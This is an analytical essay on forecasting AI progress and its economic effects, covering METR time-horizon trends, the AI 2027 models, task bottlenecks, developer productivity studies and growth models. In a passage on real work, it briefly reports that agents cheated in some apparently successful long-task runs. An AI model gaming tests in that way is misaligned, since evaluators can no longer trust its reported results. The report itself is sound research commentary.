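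Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast on 14 January. She thought the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, allowed for faster recent growth, and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later she wrote that this already felt much too conservative, and raised her expectation to over 100 hours. The November figure is near the top of her original range, so her median was too low, but it is well below her revised forecast, which was too high at least for GPT-6 Astra. She made both errors despite being one of the best-informed forecasters of this number.

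*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also estimated from the revised data that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer scale it so quickly. The tenfold rate in METR's November update suggests that the slowdown had not yet begun.

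At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would take about seven months to go from finishing week-long tasks to finishing month-long ones (167 working hours). Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that AI would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. At the recent rate, it would reach them in the summer of 2027.

### Tying the horizon to compute

A constant doubling time is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the cause is compute. Their model has two equations:

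Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, which economists use to model the production of ideas, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast.

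Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and development grew at steady rates from about 2019 to 2025. Given the two equations, that can only happen if F is a power law, so that a 1% increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the total compute, then

growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

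and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.45, and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work, which makes the multiplier about 0.9.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes built with the same methods. On logarithmic axes, horizon plotted against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a slight downward bend at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. Correcting for the larger Llama models being trained on too little text for their size removed much of the bend and raised that figure to 95%. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their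 theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute keeps growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the slight bend in the data is real, the delays are longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

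For 2026 this model gives nearly the same answer as the seven-month trend, because the slowdown hasn't begun, so it was also too low by about a factor of two. The ratio behind the forecast has changed too. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and the horizon grew at nearly equal rates. According to recent figures for OpenAI's data centres and Anthropic's spending, both are growing about fourfold a year, while the horizon has been growing tenfold, so the multiplier is no longer close to one.

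Something outside the two equations has probably raised the yield from compute. It could be reinforcement learning, since the Llama and Qwen comparison could not capture a change in how developers train models, or it could be researchers' labour. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers' labour out of their main model, and said that doing so rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI without extra chips. When they add human staff in an appendix, the result barely changes. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by 45% rather than 50%. But that calculation assumes staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, and labour from AI that does research could grow much faster.

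None of this tests the conditional part of the forecast. Growth in compute has not slowed, so nobody knows whether growth in the horizon would slow in proportion. If it would, a compute slowdown would cut the horizon's growth by the same percentage even if the multiplier is now nearer 1.7, but from a higher starting rate.

### Doublings that get shorter

The AI 2027 timelines model started from the current horizon, chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and counted the doublings in between. In its fastest version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T, the horizon after time t is

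H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t / 10T)^(−6.6)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and 6.6 comes from log 2 / log 0.9. The horizon becomes infinite at 10T.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal mainly objected that the starting horizon, H₀, hardly affects the model's forecast. If the first doubling takes seven months and the target is a horizon of one working month, the model reaches the target in 38 months from a one-hour horizon and in 61 months from a one-second horizon. Starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds less than two years, whereas it would add almost seven if the doubling time were constant. The forecast comes mostly from the assumption that doubling times shrink, and titotal found little evidence for that assumption or for the 10% figure.

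Titotal also objected to how the model added speed-ups from AI helping with research, because the same formula, run backwards, implied a past growth rate that didn't match the measured one. The team had also publicised a graph with a curve that the model hadn't produced.

Eli Lifland, the forecaster mainly responsible for the model, accepted several of these points, including the one about the graph, and the team corrected the model. But he defended the shape of the curve, arguing that an AI that can do anything a person can do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must go from finite to infinite in a finite time, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. This is a good argument that doubling times will eventually shorten, but it doesn't show that they had begun to shorten by 2025, or at what rate. METR found that a steady exponential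 fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

The early results went against the fast version. On the AI 2027 graph, the accelerating line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and doubted that anyone would release a model with eight times that horizon within the year, and nobody did. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same ratio between its two horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon was about an hour, a quarter of the forecast.

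The evidence is less clear by late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the AI 2027 curve with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and his ratios imply that the curve predicts 17 to 30 hours for recent models at 80% reliability. He also reconstructs the frontier from Epoch Capabilities Index scores and gets 26.7 hours on 1 September, which would put the curve on target. A more direct estimate, which divides GPT-6 Astra's working week by GPT-5's ratio, gives about seven hours, which means the curve is two to four times too high.

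The sequence of doubling times doesn't settle the question either. If doublings averaged 185 days in 2024, as ryan_greenblatt estimated, and each took 10% less time than the last, they would average about 146 days in 2025 and 108 in 2026. The observed figures, 135 and roughly 110, are close to that. But METR's January fit for models since 2024 already gave a doubling time of 89 days, and on that series the doublings have not shortened. The numbers also come from different sets of tasks and different periods. A single increase in the growth rate in 2024, followed by steady growth, explains them about as well, and the two explanations lead to very different forecasts for the end of 2027.

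In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its equations with the AI Futures Model. In the new model, the time horizon depends on effective compute instead of the calendar, and a parameter sets whether each doubling takes less additional effective compute than the last. AI speeds up research by writing code and choosing better experiments, whereas the old model interpolated between speed-ups at two points. This answers titotal's complaint about the speed-ups better than the one about evidence, because the parameter for shrinking doublings is still largely a judgement. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was several years later than the old one's, mostly because it assumes smaller gains from partly automated research.

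The more careful model's correction proved to be in the wrong direction, at least for the first year. In 2026, horizons grew faster than the long-run trend, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed much of a roughly twofold speed-up there to AI. In November, the model's dates were revised sharply earlier.

### Clean tasks and real work

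All these forecasts use the horizon as a stand-in for the ability to do a job, and METR warns against this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire or a freelancer. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests graded it.

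Developers can most easily train AI on tasks that a program can grade, and Ord noted in 2025 that reinforcement learning works best on these tasks. A measure built from them could therefore rise faster than general ability, and this effect would show up in the recent acceleration.

Naam estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. As Faisal summarises the figures, the horizon on real work at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

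The 33-fold gap is probably smaller than it looks. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same work, so if the companies' figures count the time of staff who know the code, part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. Another part comes from impossible requests, as Naam's critics pointed out. If 15% of employees' requests can't be done as worded, an AI must succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall, and on a curve like GPT-5's the 94% horizon is less than a fifth as long as the 80% one. This makes an 80% horizon on real requests a fragile statistic, since it would shrink about 40-fold if 19% of requests were impossible, even with no change in the AI.

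For forecasting, the size of the gap matters less than whether it changes. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at the recent rate delays every milestone by a year and a half but doesn't change the slope of the trend. Naam reports that the gap is widening, in which case no fixed delay can convert a date on METR's scale into a date for real work. The evidence so far covers about four months at one company.

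Other tests have found a gap without measuring it in hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that agents completed software projects worth days or weeks of expert time where progress was easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. They were significantly weaker where the work needed strategic judgement. Agents also cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks, so METR has to review suspicious runs before it can calculate a time horizon.

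METR's November update added kinds of tasks that the older test lacked. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

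Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. The faster forecasts depend on AI automating research, and choosing what to investigate is a large part of that research. A doubling time for tasks of this kind would therefore be more useful than another one for coding, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate it.

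## How unautomated tasks limit the gain from automated ones

An AI that can finish a week's programming on its own speeds up a software company much less than it speeds up programming, because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and persuade customers to use it. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks, or weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI companies' large ones to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

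The case for taking them seriously has four premises:

1. A finished product needs many different tasks, and all of them are essential.
2. The tasks are complements, so extra output from one does little to make up for a shortage of another.
3. AI speeds up some tasks a great deal and others hardly at all.
4. The tasks that AI can't speed up now will mostly stay that way for a long time.

If tasks are essential, complementary and unevenly automated, there is a limit to what AI can add today. A forecast for the coming decades also depends on the claim that hard tasks will stay hard, which most critics dispute.

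### Amdahl's law, Baumol's cost disease and elasticity

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the simplest version of the argument in 1967, about how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. If a part of the work that used to take a fraction *f* of the time becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If half of a ten-hour job is coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the job would still take five hours, so it would be only twice as fast. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job only 9% faster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

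In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how work that doesn't become more productive takes a growing share of spending, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour. Orchestras have to pay musicians enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The same thing happens to time in the ten-hour job, where the part that AI didn't touch goes from 50% of the hours to 91% after the tenfold speed-up.

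Amdahl's law assumes that the two kinds of work always go together in fixed proportions. A researcher who can suddenly code ten times faster might instead run more experiments and agonise less over which to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one kind of work can replace the other. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, gives the formula for a researcher who divides their time as productively as possible:

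gain in output = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent coding before AI and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. With σ at 0 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes g^β. When half the work is coding, it gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Gain if coding goes 10 times faster | Gain if coding becomes instant | Share of time still spent coding at 10 times |
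|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | no limit | 91% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, the gain has a ceiling, and the faster work takes up less and less of the day, which is Baumol's effect again. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, but the gain from a tenfold speed-up rises only from 1.8-fold to 2.3-fold as σ goes from 0 to 0.5, a difference smaller than the error in most productivity studies. Studies of moderate speed-ups are therefore weak evidence about the effects of extreme ones.

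### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Software has the best data on this, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record most of what they do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

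Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't slow down the whole, so the slowdown in the trial must have come from work that AI added, presumably writing prompts, waiting, and checking or repairing its output. The trial also shows how unreliable self-reported gains can be, because the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work.

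In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too small. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held tasks back for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, so the trial was losing the tasks with the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

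*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains in the same data. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The larger figure is still modest, but it excludes tasks that developers never submitted. METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

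### From code to shipped software

Writing working code is only part of changing a program. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for that inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

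The time saved by AI-written code depends on how much of it developers reject. Suppose that reviewing a change takes a fifth as long as writing one, and that developers rewrite every rejected change from scratch. Even if the AI writes code instantly, rejecting half of its changes means each finished change takes 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 of the old time, a gain of 1.4 times. If developers reject a tenth, the gain is 3.3 times. If they reject nothing, review time still limits the gain to five times.

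The maintainers' verdicts are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise. A few weeks before the study, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, so its scores are a weaker measure of how well agents solve new problems. The study still shows that a test score measures only one stage of the work.

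*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to merge twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before they are added to the project. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44 by April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. A more careful estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times. Output rose about threefold among the heaviest users of AI and not at all among the lightest, though productive people may use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

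Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If every change had needed human review, the company could have merged only as many as its reviewers could read. Instead, it reduced the share of pull requests that any person reviewed from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

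The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring, but developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were checking. Either much of the company's human review had been unnecessary or the problems from reducing it had yet to appear, and He and colleagues' data can't show which.

The gains from AI coding tools shrink at each step from writing code to releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared GitHub developers who adopted AI with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, in a sample of more than 100,000. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only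 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people install. In four app stores, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues fitted the constant-elasticity formula to this pattern, using one elasticity for the whole chain, and got 0.25. Their version holds human effort fixed at every later stage, so unautomated work limits output more. If code and human effort matter equally at a stage, unlimited code raises its output by only 26%, whereas someone who could move all their coding time into the other work would produce 2.5 times as much. The fixed-effort version suits a period of a few months in which nobody changes jobs, but the company studied by He and colleagues had ten months and changed its review process.

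Some of the shrinkage may have causes other than bottlenecks. AI can write long-winded code, which would raise only the line count, and a developer may prefer improving one project to starting a second. At He and colleagues' company, lines of code per developer rose about 2.3-fold at April 2026 usage and pull requests about 1.8-fold, a much smaller gap than the one between 17.3 and 2.5 in the public GitHub figures. The comparison is loose because the samples and methods differ, but it suggests that the GitHub figures overstate how much of the gain is lost between writing code and submitting it.

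Kwa argues for a higher elasticity, at least for AI research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half their time before AI, then with σ at 0, code output could at most double, because nobody would write more code than the rest of the work could use. With σ at 0.3 instead, an eightfold rise would mean that an hour of coding had become about 114 times as productive and that people now spent 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and infers that σ is at least 0.5. His colleagues at METR don't all agree with his assumptions or conclusion.

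This estimate also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central figure of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 lowers Kwa's minimum elasticity to about 0.4, which still rules out fixed proportions. Together, the two estimates suggest that the elasticity for software is well below 1, but that letting people shift their time brings a real gain. Neither estimate covers what happens when AI also takes over the stages that are now bottlenecks.

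### A bottleneck with a date

Most bottleneck arguments don't say which task will limit progress or when. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) did so for AI development, forecasting when developers would have used all the human-written text available for training language models. The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing by more than 50% a year. The stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words (between 4.6 and 17 trillion) and was growing 4% to 5% a year. The paper concluded that developers would probably exhaust the high-quality text before 2026. Low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

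The 2024 revision estimated a single stock, all the public text on the indexed web adjusted for usefulness, at about 400 trillion tokens. The median date for using it up became 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The median date would be a year earlier if developers routinely trained models on more text than their size called for.

Training sets grew about as fast as the first version had projected. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than the central estimate of the high-quality stock. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 Elon Musk was saying human training data had run out in 2024. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* argues that this is the wrong way to see what is happening.

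AI progress continued as developers filtered ordinary web text well enough to use much more of it, had models generate training data, and trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A shortage of good text may have contributed to the flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss before 2026, but its models' scores on ability tests kept rising during that period.

The later date may also be too early. The revision forecast that developers would use up the stock in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By its formula, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 18 trillion tokens, less than 5% of the stock, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast depended on single training runs continuing to grow, but at least one leading developer has found other ways to improve its models.

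When inputs are complementary, the one that grows slowest ends up limiting the rest, so it follows almost automatically that some input will become scarce. Predicting that a particular input will be scarce by a particular year also requires knowing everything that could replace it. This episode mixed up the two claims. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues listed the likely replacements, including synthetic data, better filtering and more efficient use of data, but only as reasons the forecast might be wrong, with no probabilities attached. By 2024 they thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage. Their estimates of the amount of text and its use were reasonable, but their equations had no term for substitution.

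One named bottleneck, the supply of text, is too little evidence to show that every shortage can be overcome. Text had several substitutes, but compute for running experiments, another possible limit on AI research, may have fewer.

### When the hard tasks keep changing

The ceiling in Amdahl's law applies to a fixed division between fast and slow work, but automation moves that division. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87% of the growth in American private business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with machines improving at their historical rate. Improving machines at tasks they already do soon brings little gain because the other tasks limit output, and most of the growth came from automating new tasks. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti identified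 the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool.

Treating today's ceiling as a forecast ignores the automation of further tasks, the process behind most past growth, though that process has been slow. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the set of tasks is fixed and progress means finding new ways to do them. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. With their elasticity of 0.2, the formula for freely moving workers gives a maximum gain of 2.4 times when machines do half of all tasks instantly, 18 times when they do 90%, and about 300 times when they do 99%, so the largest gains come only when few tasks are left to automate.

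The speed at which the remaining tasks are automated matters at least as much as σ. Peter McCluskey, who disputes the model's forecast of slow growth on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), estimates its historical automation rate at about 2% a year. If 2% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, going from 50% automated to 90% takes about 80 years. At 20% a year, it takes about seven. McCluskey expects AI and robots to outperform people at all the tasks growth requires by about 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Energy might then limit growth, but machines can build more power stations.

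The historical data behind the slow rate end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show an effect of present AI. This is a fair objection to the slow rate, but it doesn't establish a faster one. McCluskey bases the faster rate on METR's time-horizon trend and asserts that the trend also holds for physical work, which METR's software tasks can't show.

Coey objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity on all tasks through one shared stock of knowledge, whereas in practice inventors and companies concentrate on bottlenecks, because improving those brings the largest gain. This objection doesn't depend on a forecast about robots. The shortages of text and of code reviewers fit Coey's account. Coey also doubts that numbers fitted to forty years of data will stay the same once AI changes how people find and combine ideas, but concedes that suggesting extensions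 to a model is far easier than building them.

In software, the boundary between automated and unautomated tasks is moving quickly, as Claude Opus 5.5's borderline result at designing AI evaluations suggests. In the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a single developer produces changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, which cover only reproducing the finished code, not deciding what to change.

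This kind of effort can't remove every limit. A company can replace a human reviewer with an AI one, but the flat app-store figures depend partly on how many new apps people want to try, and better coding agents don't give people more time to try them.

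## How automated tasks add up to economic growth

Economists estimate AI's effect on growth by asking which of the economy's tasks it will take over and how much it will save on each. Most measure the result as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by the combined input of labour and capital. TFP rises when the same workers and machines produce more. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, also rises when firms give workers more machines, so the two can grow at different rates.

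### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* rests on a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in TFP equals the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the proportion by which their cost falls. If tasks worth 2% of GDP become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce 0.2% more from the same inputs. Acemoglu built the two factors from four numbers:

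TFP gain over ten years = E × P × S × W

E is the share of GDP from exposed tasks, meaning those that AI could do or speed up. Acemoglu put it at 19.9%. P is the share of those tasks for which using AI will be profitable within ten years. Its value, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision in American firms. S is the saving in labour cost. Its value, 27%, is the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service. W is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks, 0.57.

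Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6% of GDP, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 15.4%. The product of these results is 0.70%. The published maximum of 0.66% implies a slightly smaller saving, just over 14%. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered the estimate to 0.53%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

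| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, share of GDP exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5% to 68% |
| P, share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 23% to 80% |
| S, saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 27% to 40% |
| W, labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07 to 1.24 |

Their exposure figure comes from a study that rates jobs by the human abilities they require, which produces far higher numbers than studies that rate individual tasks. For P, they used the same computer-vision study as Acemoglu but assumed that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share of tasks worth automating to about half within a decade. For S, they included an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu had excluded because he considered its task too narrow. These three changes multiply the estimate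 by 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 respectively, or by about 10 in total.

Neither calculation includes new products or AI-assisted discoveries. Aghion and Bunel say their figure could therefore be a lower bound, but they also worry that a few dominant companies could hold growth back.

### Which input matters most

In a product of four numbers, the number with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values matters most. In Aghion and Bunel's ranges, exposure varies 3.7-fold, profitability 3.5-fold and the saving 1.5-fold. But the range for the saving is narrow only because it rests on three early experiments.

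Anthropic estimated a much larger saving using different data. It sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional working alone, and found that AI cut the time by about 80% on average. Weighting these savings by wages and by the time each occupation spends on each task implies 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth. *AI Economics*, a 2026 blog post, compares the two calculations and puts them roughly 16 times apart.

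Most of that gap comes from the saving per task. A task that takes 80% less time is done five times as fast, which Anthropic counts as a saving of 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5), about six times Acemoglu's 0.27. Dividing Anthropic's ten-year gain of 18% by 1.61 implies that the affected tasks make up about 11% of labour costs, only 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%.

Using the logarithm assumes that a task's share of spending stays constant as the task gets cheaper. If tasks are complements, that share shrinks. With an elasticity of substitution of zero, speeding up 11% of the work fivefold raises output by 10%, compared with 20% under Anthropic's assumption. Bottlenecks can therefore halve the estimate at most, because such a small part of the economy changes. The 80% time saving is a weaker assumption. It leaves out the time people spend checking the work or returning to it later, and Anthropic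 notes that randomised trials have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss. If the true saving were 40%, the same calculation would give 0.57 points a year rather than 1.8.

More recent inputs give a result in between. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reapplied Acemoglu's framework and counted about 42% of current jobs as exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities. For P, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range now looks more reasonable than the middle, because it assumes that costs halve every year and the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen faster than that. With E at 42%, P at 80% and S between 27% and 40%, the formula gives 0.5 to 0.8 points a year. This is rough, because the 42% is a share of jobs, not of GDP, but it is close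 to estimates from more detailed models of separate industries. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.25 to 0.6 points, and *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) finds up to 0.9 points across 65 American industries.

The formula has no term for how much people use AI once they have it. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. If those workers had used it for every exposed task, with Acemoglu's saving of 27%, the gain would already be 0.42 × 0.41 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 2.7%. Spread over 2023 to 2025, that is 0.9 percentage points a year. Official TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year, so only about 0.4 points would be left for all other sources of progress. Most users probably give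 AI only a small part of the work they could. Intensity of use is probably the most important input over the next few years, and it is also the one with the least data.

### What explosive growth requires

Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever values are put into it. If every task were exposed, every use were profitable and labour costs fell to zero, it would give a 57% gain over ten years, or 4.6% a year. The models that allow much faster growth use different equations, in which more output leads to more of the things that produce it.

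In an ordinary growth model, savings buy machines, but each additional machine adds less because the number of workers is limited. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) asked what happens when machines can do every task. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Replacing all workers with machines would not by itself cause explosive growth. If a country saves 25% of its output, has capital worth three years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year, full automation would give it an ordinary growth rate of 3.3% a year. But growth would keep rising if technology kept raising output per unit of capital, and would reach 20% a year if that ratio tripled. Growth accelerates most when machines also do the research that improves technology, because more output then pays for more research. For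 explosive growth, the model by Aghion and his co-authors therefore requires AI to automate the production of both goods and ideas, completely or nearly so. Until then, bottlenecks can hold growth to an ordinary pace.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) made the argument about ideas more general. Once somebody has an idea, everyone can use it, so an economy that doubles its workers, machines and stock of ideas more than doubles its output. Today growth does not feed itself this way because the number of workers does not rise with output. If AI can replace workers generally, and firms can add more of it by buying chips, then higher output can increase the supply of labor, which raises output further. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. They judged most of the nine counterarguments they reviewed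 unlikely to be decisive, but said that regulation and physical bottlenecks made high confidence unwarranted.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI can do more complex tasks as computing power grows. The outcome depends on how human work is distributed across the ranking. If there is no limit to how complex tasks get, and enough of them are highly complex, people always have work to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a most complex task, AI eventually automates all work and wages collapse. Fast growth requires the second case, but nobody has measured the upper end of the distribution. The closest measurement is METR's ranking of software tasks by how long they take people, which covers only one kind of work.

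Epoch AI's GATE (2025) connects this kind of economy to a compute model like the Direct Approach. More effective compute automates more tasks, automation raises output, and investors choose how much of that output to spend on more compute. Adjustment costs make a very rapid build-up expensive. For growth to become explosive, compute must be what limits automation, the tasks not yet automated must not hold output back too much, and investors must be willing to spend heavily before the returns arrive. GATE also needs an estimate of the compute required for full automation, which is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the model is mainly useful for working out what follows from a given estimate.

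### The tasks that are left

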